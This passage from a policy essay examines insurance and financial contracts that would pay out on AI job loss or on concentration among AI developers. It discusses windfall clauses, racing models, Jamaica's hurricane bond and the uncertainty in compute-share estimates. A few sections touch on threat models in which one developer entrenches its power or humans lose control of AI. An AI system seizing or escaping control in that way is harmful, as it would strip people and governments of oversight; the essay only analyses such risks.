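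OpenAI's own summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, mentions "defined thresholds" without giving any. It separately suggests shifting taxes towards capital and gains from AI, but does not earmark the revenue for the safety nets. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as a starting point for discussion. An insurer would need much more, starting with a numerical threshold and the name of the statistical series it applies to.

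Some of that work is under way. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants for 14 projects. The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, will design a prototype of "livelihood insurance" that pays when an occupation changes broadly, which is similar to what SingularityShield's index is meant to detect. A commission run by two other think tanks will match observable signs of disruption to policies. The results are due in 2027.

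Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes OpenAI's warning that AI will have failed to deliver on its promise if it ends up "controlled by, and benefiting only a few" while most people lack access to its opportunities. Yet the proposed triggers measure wages and unemployment. The proposal therefore puts the fourth view into practice by insuring against the effects of concentration while still treating concentration as a concern.

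### Unclear causes, late figures and mobile profits

Unemployment rises for many reasons, so a contract that pays only for unemployment caused by AI needs a way to distinguish it from unemployment caused by a recession or a change in trade. In *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, the Searchlight Institute warns against limiting help to workers in particular industries that AI disrupts. It likens this approach to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a lapsed US programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade, whose strict eligibility rules kept many workers out. Searchlight would rather expand benefits for all unemployed people.

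An insurance contract could pay whenever unemployment passed 12 per cent, whatever the cause. The buyer and insurer would not have to argue about AI's role, but the insurer would also be covering financial crises and pandemics, and would charge for them. The buyer has to either pay for risks it did not want to insure or argue about causes after people have lost their jobs.

Inequality figures can also arrive years late. When Ayres and Edlin made their proposal in December 2011, their latest data on top incomes were for 2006, so a tax based on them would have responded to conditions before the financial crisis. Employment figures come out much sooner, so they are a better basis for help with next month's rent.

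Profits are easier to move than jobs. *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls* (Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler, 2025) studies oil, gas and mining multinationals, whose physical assets cannot move. It finds that the companies still booked a third of their profits in countries where they extracted nothing, and that when commodity prices jumped, part of the windfall went to low-tax countries. In a policy brief, Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025) conclude that a global minimum tax may not be enough to protect governments' revenue, and that special windfall taxes need strong safeguards against avoidance. AI developers own mostly software and contracts, which should be easier to move than a mine.

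The Windfall Clause partly addresses this by using the whole group's consolidated accounts, so moving profit from an American subsidiary to an Irish one does not change the total. But it does not help when the profit goes to a separate company. Anthropic's lease of computing power from SpaceX, for example, costs $15 billion a year, which reduces Anthropic's profit and adds to SpaceX's revenue. Legitimate deals like this could leave a windfall from AI divided among labs, cloud companies and chipmakers, each below the threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that stock market value might be a better measure than profit, because a firm cannot easily push it down without upsetting its shareholders. But the firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

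Another difficulty is that the loss may outlast the payouts. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, argues that insurance suits brief spells of unemployment caused by AI, while large-scale, persistent joblessness calls for an income guarantee. Twelve months of half pay helps someone who will find another job but does little for someone whose skills will never be in demand again.

Lasting unemployment would also cut off the premiums, since most social insurance relies on contributions from workers. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes a compulsory public scheme to which heavy users of AI would contribute more, so that money would keep coming in as payrolls shrank. Recipients who went on to earn more than $400,000 a year within five years would repay part of their benefits. One acknowledged drawback is that the charge could discourage smaller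 businesses from using AI.

### Owning assets instead of collecting a payout

The economist Robin Hanson would have workers buy their protection from investors, with no insurance company involved. His plan begins by defining an event E, for instance that the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in under ten years, before some date D. A fund then buys a broad mix of the world's shares, bonds and property, and splits each unit into two claims. One becomes an ordinary unit if E happens by the date, and the other becomes an ordinary unit if it does not. Since exactly one of them will pay, their prices must add up to the price of the whole:

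p(A) = p(A if E) + p(A if not E)

Suppose a unit costs $100, investors put the chance of E at 5 per cent, and they expect the fund to be worth the same either way. Workers can buy the "if E" claim for $5 and investors can buy the "if not E" claim for $95. If machines take most jobs, the worker's $5 turns into a $100 holding. If they don't, the investor gets a $100 holding for $95, a gain of about 5 per cent over someone who bought the fund. Nobody has to trust an insurer to find the money, because the assets are there from the start, like the investors' money in a catastrophe bond.

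This arrangement still has a trigger, since someone must eventually declare whether E has happened. If participation fell only to 12 per cent, the claims would expire worthless. But workers don't need to wait for the declaration, which is an advantage over a contract tied to official statistics. If investors came to think E had a 50 per cent chance, the $5 claim would be worth about $50, and people who had lost their jobs early could sell it to live on. Workers who bought whole units of the fund would need no trigger, but they would pay $100 for the protection that the split claim provides for $5.

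Hanson also suggests reading the ratio of the two prices, p(A if E) / p(A), as a forecast of when machines might take most jobs. This ratio would probably be too high. If machines made capital so productive that the fund was worth twice as much after E, a 5 per cent chance of E would give a ratio of about 9.5 per cent.

Hanson's estimate of the cost is more open to dispute. He puts the cost of insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1 per cent annual risk at about $300 a year, but that buys only one year's wages. Replacing the wage permanently would take $750,000 if capital returned 4 per cent a year, and the insurance would cost $7,500 a year, a quarter of the wage. If machines raised the return to 20 per cent, $150,000 would be enough and the annual cost would fall to $1,500. Some people say workers can't afford enough cover. Hanson answers that workers can build it up slowly, and that technology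 firms could buy it for their employees or cities for their residents. He thinks the law may have to change first, because existing rules may stop anyone from selling such claims to ordinary workers.

### Would the winners honour the payout?

Any payment that depends on a few companies becoming extraordinarily rich falls due when those companies are hardest to force to pay. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* makes this objection to the Windfall Clause, arguing that a firm earning more than 1 per cent of world output might get the commitment overturned, find a way around it, or ignore it. Under the clause's brackets, a firm earning 10 per cent of world output would give away about 1.81 per cent of world output, or about 18 per cent of its profits. The paper mistakenly puts the figure at only about 1.81 per cent of profits, but the larger amount would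 give the firm more reason not to pay.

Some historical evidence suggests that governments would remain stronger than the firm. The Collective Intelligence Project points out that the revenue of the Bell System, the US telephone monopoly, peaked at about 0.4 per cent of world output in the 1970s, and that the US government later broke it up. Britain nationalised the East India Company even though it had private armies. A government might well act against an AI developer long before the developer's profits reached 1 per cent of world output.

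That might not help the people waiting for the money. If the government broke up the developer, each part might fall below the threshold. If it nationalised the developer, it might keep the profits within the country. O'Keefe and colleagues expect other countries to object if a government seized a firm that had promised them a share, but objections don't oblige anyone to pay. Citizens of the developer's own country have more protection. As the Project Syndicate commentary argues, later governments could change an inequality insurance scheme but would find it politically difficult to cut benefits that many people already received. That protection lasts only while politicians need those citizens' votes, and it doesn't extend to foreigners.

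A company's promise can also lapse much earlier, without any seizure of power. OpenAI once capped its first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, a model that O'Keefe and colleagues considered for the Windfall Clause. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has since restructured into a more traditional for-profit company. The clause would be somewhat harder to drop, because the firm would sign it with an outside body that could sue.

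Hanson's plan faces the same objection. If the people who owned the machines took over the government, they might refuse to recognise the workers' assets. He replies that capitalists generally want governments to enforce property rights, so workers who own capital can expect to keep its returns. He thinks workers would take a greater risk by relying on the goodwill of voters to save them from starvation.

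His reply is convincing as long as ownership is spread widely among the rich. Workers' funds would contain the same shares as everyone else's, so a government that cancelled them would alarm every other shareholder. The reply is much less convincing if one small group controls both the machines and the state, since that group could protect its own property and confiscate the rest. The "if E" claims would be especially vulnerable before the event, because workers would hold most of them and a government could cancel them without touching ordinary shares.

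Selling early is the best protection Hanson's plan offers, because a worker who has already sold doesn't depend on a later payout. An insurance contract could offer something similar by paying in stages. It could release a fifth of the money each time a developer's profit rose by another 0.2 per cent of world output, up to 1 per cent. The buyer would then have four-fifths of the payout before profit reached 1 per cent, or $1.2 trillion, which O'Keefe and colleagues would call a windfall.

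## Does concentration track a loss worth insuring?

Contracts that pay out according to compute shares or the number of leading developers are based on the assumption that the buyer is worse off when fewer organisations develop frontier AI. Some researchers fear that a single dominant developer would be a disaster, while others think fewer rivals would make a disaster less likely. Before an insurer can price the cover, it has to know at least whether concentration raises or lowers the buyer's expected losses.

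### The danger of domination

Stead and Hobbs describe an extreme case that begins with a gain in power, perhaps through a capability lead that builds gradually or opens suddenly when a lab's AI begins to improve itself. Disempowerment and entrenchment would still have to follow. On entrenchment, they point out that rulers have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and officials who could turn against them, much as company heads depend on boards and senior executives. AI systems that did those people's work would remove this check. Ordinary people also have leverage because employers need workers and armies need soldiers, but automation could weaken it.

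A measure of concentration captures a lab's gain in power but not any resulting loss to others. A lab could use 80 per cent of all frontier compute and still obey the courts, pay its taxes and sell to everyone. A contract triggered by concentration therefore pays when the danger is high, whether or not a loss occurs. A buyer who needs the money before a lab becomes entrenched may accept that, but many payouts would probably come in years when no harm followed.

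The fear also applies to countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the possibility that the first country to build AI far more capable than people could dominate all the others. Some analysts they cite doubt this. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against such an opponent, and others expect spying to eliminate any lead.

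Rendall and colleagues worry most about the race that this prospect sets off. The other side might win, the race might lead to war, or humans might lose control of the AI. This makes shares by country an awkward trigger. If China caught up with the United States, the HHI by country would fall, but Rendall and colleagues expect a shifting balance of power to make war more likely.

### Would fewer rivals race less?

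The opposite case starts from a developer that wants to slow down but is afraid to do so alone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026) is that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win.

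Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar argument. The model covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

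In Gan's main case, delay reduces the danger because safety research has more time to catch up. Gan calculates a hurdle, which is how much danger an extra month must remove before a lab will accept the delay:

Hurdle for a racing lab = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Hurdle under a common rule = r

N is the number of labs and r is the discount rate, 0.25 per cent a month. κ is how strongly an early finish improves the odds of winning (7.5 per cent a month), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term contains N because each lab counts only one Nth of the extra danger it creates. The second is the reward for beating the others. For three labs, with π at one half, the hurdle is:

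3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month

The percentages refer to cumulative hazard, H, from which the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A racing lab accepts another month only if it lowers H by about 0.083, whereas a rule that binds every lab would impose the month for a reduction of 0.0025. The results are:

| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
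|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95%, the most possible | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Going from three labs to two adds less than ten months to the takeoff period, while a common rule adds 51 months without changing the number of labs. A contract whose payout depended only on the number of labs would therefore pay the same with or without the rule.

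The result that more labs make each lab race harder depends on the industry's total hazard staying the same at a given research share, however many labs there are, so that each lab's portion shrinks as others join. If every new lab instead brings its own full hazard, the hurdle with Gan's numbers is 7.5 per cent for two labs, 8.25 for three and 7.5 again for five, so five labs would each race a little less hard than three. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because something can go wrong in more places.

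Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three labs as assumptions from a scenario by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, and then sets κ so that the labs choose to spend half their compute on research. The 69 months follows from these assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a much smaller gain. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

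Gan's model also leaves out losses to anyone other than the labs and anything the winner might do with its power. With only one lab (N = 1), the hurdle falls to r, so a monopolist would be as cautious as three labs under a common rule. A buyer who believed this model and feared only catastrophe would want insurance against new labs entering the field.

### Two rivals can race or hold back

Even when the number of firms is fixed, they may either race or hold back. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety improves at a steady rate, and whenever the more capable firm's capabilities exceed the level of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

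Let α be how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β how fast it shrinks with its rival's, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development. The outcome depends on λ, the hazard the firms would face by racing, expressed as a constant rate:

| Hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or holding back |
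| λ above (1 − g)α | Holding back, but not racing throughout |

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has a hazard of 0.9, which is between them, so the same two firms could race forever or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do. If the firms were equal in size, the HHI would be 5,000 in both cases.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that holding back is harder when firms can hide unreleased models, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Outside evaluators who reported on those models could therefore make a race less likely without changing market shares. The paper's model has only two firms, so it gives no evidence on whether a third would make restraint harder.

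### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play such a race. Their analysis covers 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units of the game's currency but might suffer a setback and lose everything:

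Chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played unsafely

The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner in the 90 per cent group who had played unsafely in six of the nine rounds had a 60 per cent chance of losing everything.

The hypotheses the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum of 90 per cent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that, among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent's last choice had been unsafe.

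The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safely, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice rose slightly with each step of lead.

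If the effect is real, a long lead might let the leader relax while those behind cut corners. Contracts that pay when the leader gets too far ahead would then be tied to a real danger, though not the danger of domination. The experiment cannot show whether fewer competitors are safer, because every race had two players. Its setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt others too.

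Models and games like these help identify which facts matter. A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Games can show how volunteers respond to a rival when the stakes are small, but real labs also answer to investors, regulators and the public. None of this research estimates the probability that the buyer suffers a loss once concentration has risen, which is the figure an insurer needs most.

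### Four events with the same reading

Take the four developers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent again, and suppose the two largest become one. The HHI rises to 5,400 whatever brought them together:

| Event | What happens | Why the buyer might lose | Why the buyer might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | The largest developer buys the second | Customers have one fewer supplier to turn to | There is one fewer rival in the race |
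| Bankruptcy | The second fails and the largest takes over its chips and customers | The survivor can raise prices | A careless competitor may have gone |
| Government takeover | One state seizes both | The state can use the AI for surveillance or war | Security may improve |
| Treaty project | Several governments pool both labs | The members could abuse their position | The project has time to pause |

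The treaty project is the hardest case for a concentration trigger, because some people would set up such a project to prevent a catastrophe. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note from a research organisation, proposes one in detail. Member countries would ban frontier training outside the project, giving it 100 per cent of that training within their borders. The hoped-for benefits are less racing and the freedom to stop for a few months at a crucial point, but Forethought lists the concentration and abuse of power among the main drawbacks compared with regulated private companies.

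The proposal therefore includes checks that market share does not measure. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. But major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of at least six of the nine founding countries. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for the data centres. A project run by the United States alone could have the same share of compute without any of these checks, and Forethought thinks it would carry a greater risk of dictatorship.

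Whether a government loses also depends on its relationship to the project. Under the proposal, non-members that agreed not to train frontier models would receive equity, cheap access and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade. A concentration contract would pay both groups the same. The parties could exclude any project that the buyer has joined, which is easy to check, but a non-member might also benefit from the project.

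### Basis risk and Jamaica's hurricane bond

Basis risk, the risk that the trigger and the loss diverge, is a problem even when everybody agrees whether a higher reading means a larger or smaller loss. Lower air pressure at a hurricane's centre is a good indicator of a stronger storm, and a stronger storm does more damage, other things being equal.

In 2024 Jamaica bought $150 million of hurricane cover, financed by a catastrophe bond that the World Bank issued. The contract divided the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. If the centre of a storm crossed a box and the storm's central pressure was at or below that box's threshold, Jamaica would receive between 30 and 100 per cent of the $150 million.

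Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica that July. According to Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, the storm's central pressure was 959 millibars at its closest approach and then rose. Early tracking data put the storm in two boxes, with payout thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars. A neighbouring box had a threshold of 960, so a slightly different path might have released at least $45 million. A later analysis by one of the bond's investors, reported by Insurance Journal, found that Beryl had crossed six boxes without reaching the required pressure in any of them.

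Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl, although Stabroek News' *Jamaica ‘taking in the numbers’ in Beryl’s violent Caribbean visit* (2024) put the cost of the storm at J$32 billion, or about US$200 million. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) reports that a group of countries vulnerable to climate change blamed rigid triggers that protect investors. World Bank officials replied that looser triggers would cost more, and one of them, Michael Bennett, described the trigger as the central term of the bond.

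Conor Meenan, a risk-finance adviser, doubts that this was basis risk. In Artemis' *Jamaica’s disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*, he points out that Jamaica bought the bond for losses expected about once in 42 years. Beryl was Jamaica's fifth most damaging storm in 25 years, which suggests that a storm like it comes roughly once every five years. Jamaica also had other money available, including a $207 million credit line that it apparently didn't use. His defence works because Jamaica had decided beforehand which storms the bond was for. The buyer of a concentration contract would also need to decide beforehand whether it was insuring against lost tax revenue, a foreign monopoly or a catastrophe.

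Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025 and triggered the full $150 million payout. The calculation agent, AIR Worldwide (World Bank, 2025), used the storm's path and central pressure as reported by the US National Hurricane Center. It confirmed the payout nine days after landfall, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). The actuary Xuan You writes in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* that the government had the money by December.

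The bond covered a little over 1 per cent of Jamaica's losses from Hurricane Melissa, as estimated by March 2026. GFDRR's *World Bank, IDB, Estimate Hurricane Melissa Damage to Jamaica Totals All-Time-High* put the physical damage at $8.8 billion, or 41 per cent of a year's GDP. Our Today's *Total loss and damage from Melissa estimated at US $12.2 billion* (2026) gave a figure nearly 40 per cent higher, because officials had by then added other losses.

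Investors lost all their money on the 2024 bond, but World Bank (2026) reports that investors wanted more of its replacement than was on offer. The new bond provides $200 million over four years. Its modelled chance of paying something is 3.86 per cent a year, up from 2.34 per cent for the 2024 bond, though a different firm did the modelling. Investors receive a margin of 6.75 per cent a year, which is 2.7 times the expected loss of 2.48 per cent. They accept that price because modellers can simulate storms and estimate how often each box would trigger a payout. Nobody can simulate AI developers in the same way to estimate how often a bond tied to their concentration would pay out.

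### How often a concentration contract could miss

Suppose a concentration trigger fires in 10 per cent of years. A loss follows in 60 per cent of those years, and in 5 per cent of the others. Over 1,000 years of this kind, the results would be:

| | Loss | No loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Trigger does not fire | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

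Of the 100 payouts, 40 come in years without a loss, and 45 of the 105 losses (about 43 per cent) go unpaid. A loss is twelve times as likely in a year when the trigger fires, but so many more years pass without it firing that they still contain those 45 losses. The insurer expects to make 100 payouts for every 60 that meet a loss, so the buyer pays $1.67 for each dollar that covers a loss, before the insurer adds its margin.

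The 60 per cent figure is invented, and the dispute over racing is largely about what it should be. If a loss followed in only 20 per cent of trigger years, 80 per cent of payouts would come in years without a loss, and 69 per cent of losses would bring no payout. If having fewer developers made AI development safer, losses might be rarer in trigger years, say 5 per cent against 10 per cent in other years. The buyer would then collect mostly in years without a loss while still paying premiums in years with one, which is worse than no insurance. All these figures assume that the agent measures concentration correctly.

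### Adding a condition about oversight

A contract could reduce the unnecessary payouts by paying only if one developer's share passes the threshold and no outside body has the power to inspect its models and stop their release. This trigger comes closer to the uncontestable power that Stead and Hobbs fear. It would probably exclude a treaty project with working kill switches and still cover a private monopoly.

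Suppose outside oversight exists in 30 of the 40 trigger years without a loss, but also in 10 of the 60 years with one:

| | Concentration alone | Concentration and no oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Payouts in 1,000 years | 100 | 60 |
| Payouts that meet no loss | 40% | 17% |
| Losses that go unpaid | 43% | 52% |
| Cost of each useful dollar, before the insurer's margin | $1.67 | $1.20 |

Adding a requirement makes the cover cheaper and directs a larger share of payouts to actual losses, but it also leaves more losses unpaid. The requirement can only remove payouts, so the 45 losses that occur when the trigger hasn't fired remain unpaid.

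The insurer and the buyer could also argue about whether a developer has outside oversight. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish the results. An insurer that didn't want to pay would say that a signatory has outside oversight. The buyer would reply that an auditor who can't stop a release provides little oversight. After a government takeover, the government would presumably say that it provides the oversight, and a foreign buyer would disagree.

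The parties could avoid some of these disputes by replacing "oversight" with facts that a calculation agent can check. For instance, the condition might be that no law in force lets a named regulator block a release, or that the regulator has published no inspection report on the developer in the past 12 months. But a developer powerful enough to dominate a country might also control its regulator, which could keep publishing reports. The contract would then pay nothing, even though this is the situation the buyer wanted to insure against.

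Splitting the payout would limit that damage. Half the money could be paid for concentration alone, and the other half only if oversight was also lacking. In the example, the buyer would get the full sum in 50 of the loss years and half of it in the 10 loss years when oversight existed, at least on paper. The buyer would also get half the sum in 30 years when it had lost nothing, and each useful dollar would cost about $1.45.

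## Can the figures be verified?

The examples so far assume that a developer's share is known, but most AI labs do not publish how many chips they use. The calculation agent would therefore have to rely on estimates, and the parties would need to know how inaccurate those estimates could be.

### From a chip sale to a published share

Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's share of the five leading US labs' compute from data on sales, ownership, rentals and use.

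Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, but seldom reports how many chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates the number by splitting the revenue among chip models, using comments from Nvidia's earnings reports, and dividing each part by a price estimated from press reports and analysts' figures. For Google's TPUs, it estimates how much Google paid Broadcom, which handles their production, and divides that by a price estimated from production costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin.

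Epoch's estimate can be checked against a total from Nvidia's chief executive, who said the company had shipped 3 million of its Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch's method gives 2.54 million, about 15 per cent fewer. Epoch suggests that the prices it used may be slightly too high, or that it may have assigned too much revenue to the previous generation of chips.

Many of the chips sold are not yet running. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI doesn't adjust its ownership figures for the time a finished server takes to reach its owner, and installation can add weeks or months. The figures also leave out Nvidia's inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

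Epoch then divides the chips among owners. It credits all TPUs sold up to the end of 2025 to Google, but Nvidia's chips are harder to allocate. Nvidia has said only that its four or five largest customers together account for about half of its data-centre revenue. To split that half, Epoch uses estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia, and compares them with the customers' capital spending. Most of these estimates date from 2024 or early 2025, but Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. For most of the chips, Epoch is therefore extending customer shares that were mostly estimated before the bulk of the 2025 shipments.

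Owners rent out part of their computing capacity, mostly under private contracts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily show who uses it, since many can be used remotely. Company filings contain hints about who the customers are. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, got 45 per cent of its revenue in early 2026 from one customer and 20 per cent from another. Epoch AI infers that the two are almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI.

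Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute served Google Cloud in 2025. But some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, so Epoch has to estimate DeepMind's part of each half. It uses 35 per cent for the cloud half and 57 per cent for the other, which gives 46 per cent overall, and says the result involves "significant guesswork". The range widens as the calculation goes on:

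| Google's compute at the end of 2025 | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Installed and running | 3.42 million | 2.62–4.55 million |
| Used by DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |

The top of the range is 1.4 times the bottom for chips owned, but 2.5 times for chips used by DeepMind.

The last step is to divide by the five labs' total compute. With the other four labs at their median estimates, DeepMind's range gives it a share of 18 to 36 per cent. The other estimates are uncertain too. Epoch's main evidence for Anthropic, for instance, is the memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its own investors. OpenAI has the highest median estimate of the five, but if the errors in its estimate and DeepMind's are independent, there is nearly a 40 per cent chance that DeepMind was using more compute.

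Some errors cancel out when chip counts are converted to shares. If Epoch has set all of Nvidia's prices 10 per cent too high, it undercounts every customer's Nvidia chips by the same proportion, and their shares of Nvidia's total don't change. Google's share of all AI chips would still be wrong, because most of its chips are TPUs.

Epoch AI intends its ownership figures to inform researchers, policymakers and the public. It advises against using them to assess a company's assets in financial terms, and says they are "not intended to serve as a tool for financial analysis" of the companies. The warning does not mention insurance, but a contract that paid out hundreds of millions of dollars based on one of these figures would require a more reliable figure than financial analysis does.

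### How a measurement error affects the payout

Suppose a contract pays when one lab's share exceeds 40 per cent. The agent estimates the share at 38 per cent, with a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 3 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve and the agent has no other information about the share, the chance that the true figure is above the threshold is:

1 − Φ((40 − 38) ÷ 3) = 1 − Φ(0.67) ≈ 25%

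Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The buyer gets nothing, although there is about a one in four chance that it should have been paid. The chance depends on both the estimate and its precision:

| Estimated share | Standard error of 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | Almost 0% | 9% | 21% |
| 38% | 2% | 25% | 34% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 42% | 98% | 75% | 66% |
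| 44% | Almost 100% | 91% | 79% |

Today's estimates would not achieve a standard error as low as 3 percentage points. A 90 per cent range is about 3.3 standard errors wide, so Epoch's range for OpenAI implies a standard error of about 3.4 points in OpenAI's share of the five labs' total, even if the other four estimates are exactly right. The figure for DeepMind is about 5.4 points.

Frequent measurement makes a mistaken payout more likely. If the true share stays at 38 per cent and the agent publishes a new estimate each quarter, each estimate has a 25 per cent chance of exceeding 40 per cent. The chance that at least one of four does so is 69 per cent. Requiring two consecutive estimates above the threshold cuts this to 16 per cent. Both figures assume that each quarter's error is independent of the last, but a method that overstates a lab's share in March will probably overstate it again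 in June.

A sliding scale reduces the cost of an error. The contract could pay $10 million for each percentage point above 35, up to $100 million at 45, instead of paying the full $100 million at 40 per cent. An error of 3 points would then change the payout by at most $30 million.

### Which figure, and from what date

Nobody will ever learn the exact share, so the contract has to pay on a particular published figure. "OpenAI's share of compute" is too vague to identify one. A usable definition would name the publisher, the labs included in the total, the unit, and the dates of measurement and publication.

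Estimates can be published long after the date they describe. In September 2026, Epoch published its estimates of how much compute the five labs had at the end of December 2025, nearly nine months earlier. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025. At that pace, it could have grown to almost three times the published figure by the time the estimates came out.

Later revisions can be large. In January 2026 Epoch AI changed its assumptions about which TPU models Google was buying, and its estimate of the computing power of all TPUs rose by 36 per cent, although the estimated number of chips rose by only about 5 per cent. A revision of that size to the figures for the end of 2025 would raise Google's share of the world's AI compute from about 21 to 25 per cent. That revision alone would have triggered a full payout on a contract that paid above 23 per cent.

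Two months later Epoch cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. It had inferred the first figure from the data centres where Amazon was installing the chips, and based the second on Amazon's disclosure. The difference was equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s, more than SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

The simplest rule would be to use the first published figure and allow no revisions. This would settle the claim quickly, but it would have made the higher estimate for Amazon final. Allowing revisions indefinitely would be worse, since a government might have to return money it had already spent on benefits. A reasonable compromise is to use the figure as it stands on a fixed date, perhaps three months after first publication, which would give companies time to correct an obvious error.

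The parties could also name one version of Epoch's published code in the contract and have the agent run it with new data. That would prevent a change of assumptions from triggering a payout, but it would also preserve any mistakes in the code. Epoch once found that a bug had made its Nvidia model use higher prices than intended. Correcting it raised the estimated number of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia appeared to have disclosed, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. An agent forbidden to use judgement could have fixed the bug without adjusting the price assumptions, which would have made the estimate worse.

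Akimitsu's study of the AI supply chain is a good model for publishing figures. Each figure has a source and a stated level of confidence, and the code is public, so an insurer and a buyer could both reproduce the result. They would still have to decide whether to trust the inputs, because a bad estimate would give them both the same wrong answer.

### Stronger evidence

Governments and companies hold better records than outside researchers can see, though none of the current ones amounts to a count of the chips each lab uses:

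| Source | What it shows | Who can see it | In force? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited company filings | Revenue and spending, sometimes chips or power | Anyone | Yes, for listed companies | Most customers' names, and labs that are not listed |
| US state AI laws | Large developers, their main owners and their safety plans | Partly public, partly state officials only | California's is; New York's and Illinois's start in January 2027 | How many chips a lab owns or uses |
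| EU AI Act | Compute used to train a model | The EU's AI Office, on request | Yes | A lab's total compute, and models kept off the EU market |
| Export-licence records | Approved exports and their buyers | The licensing government | Yes | Domestic sales and smuggling |
| Chip registers in draft agreements | Where chips are, what type and how many | The agreement's own agency | No | Hidden sites and countries that do not join |
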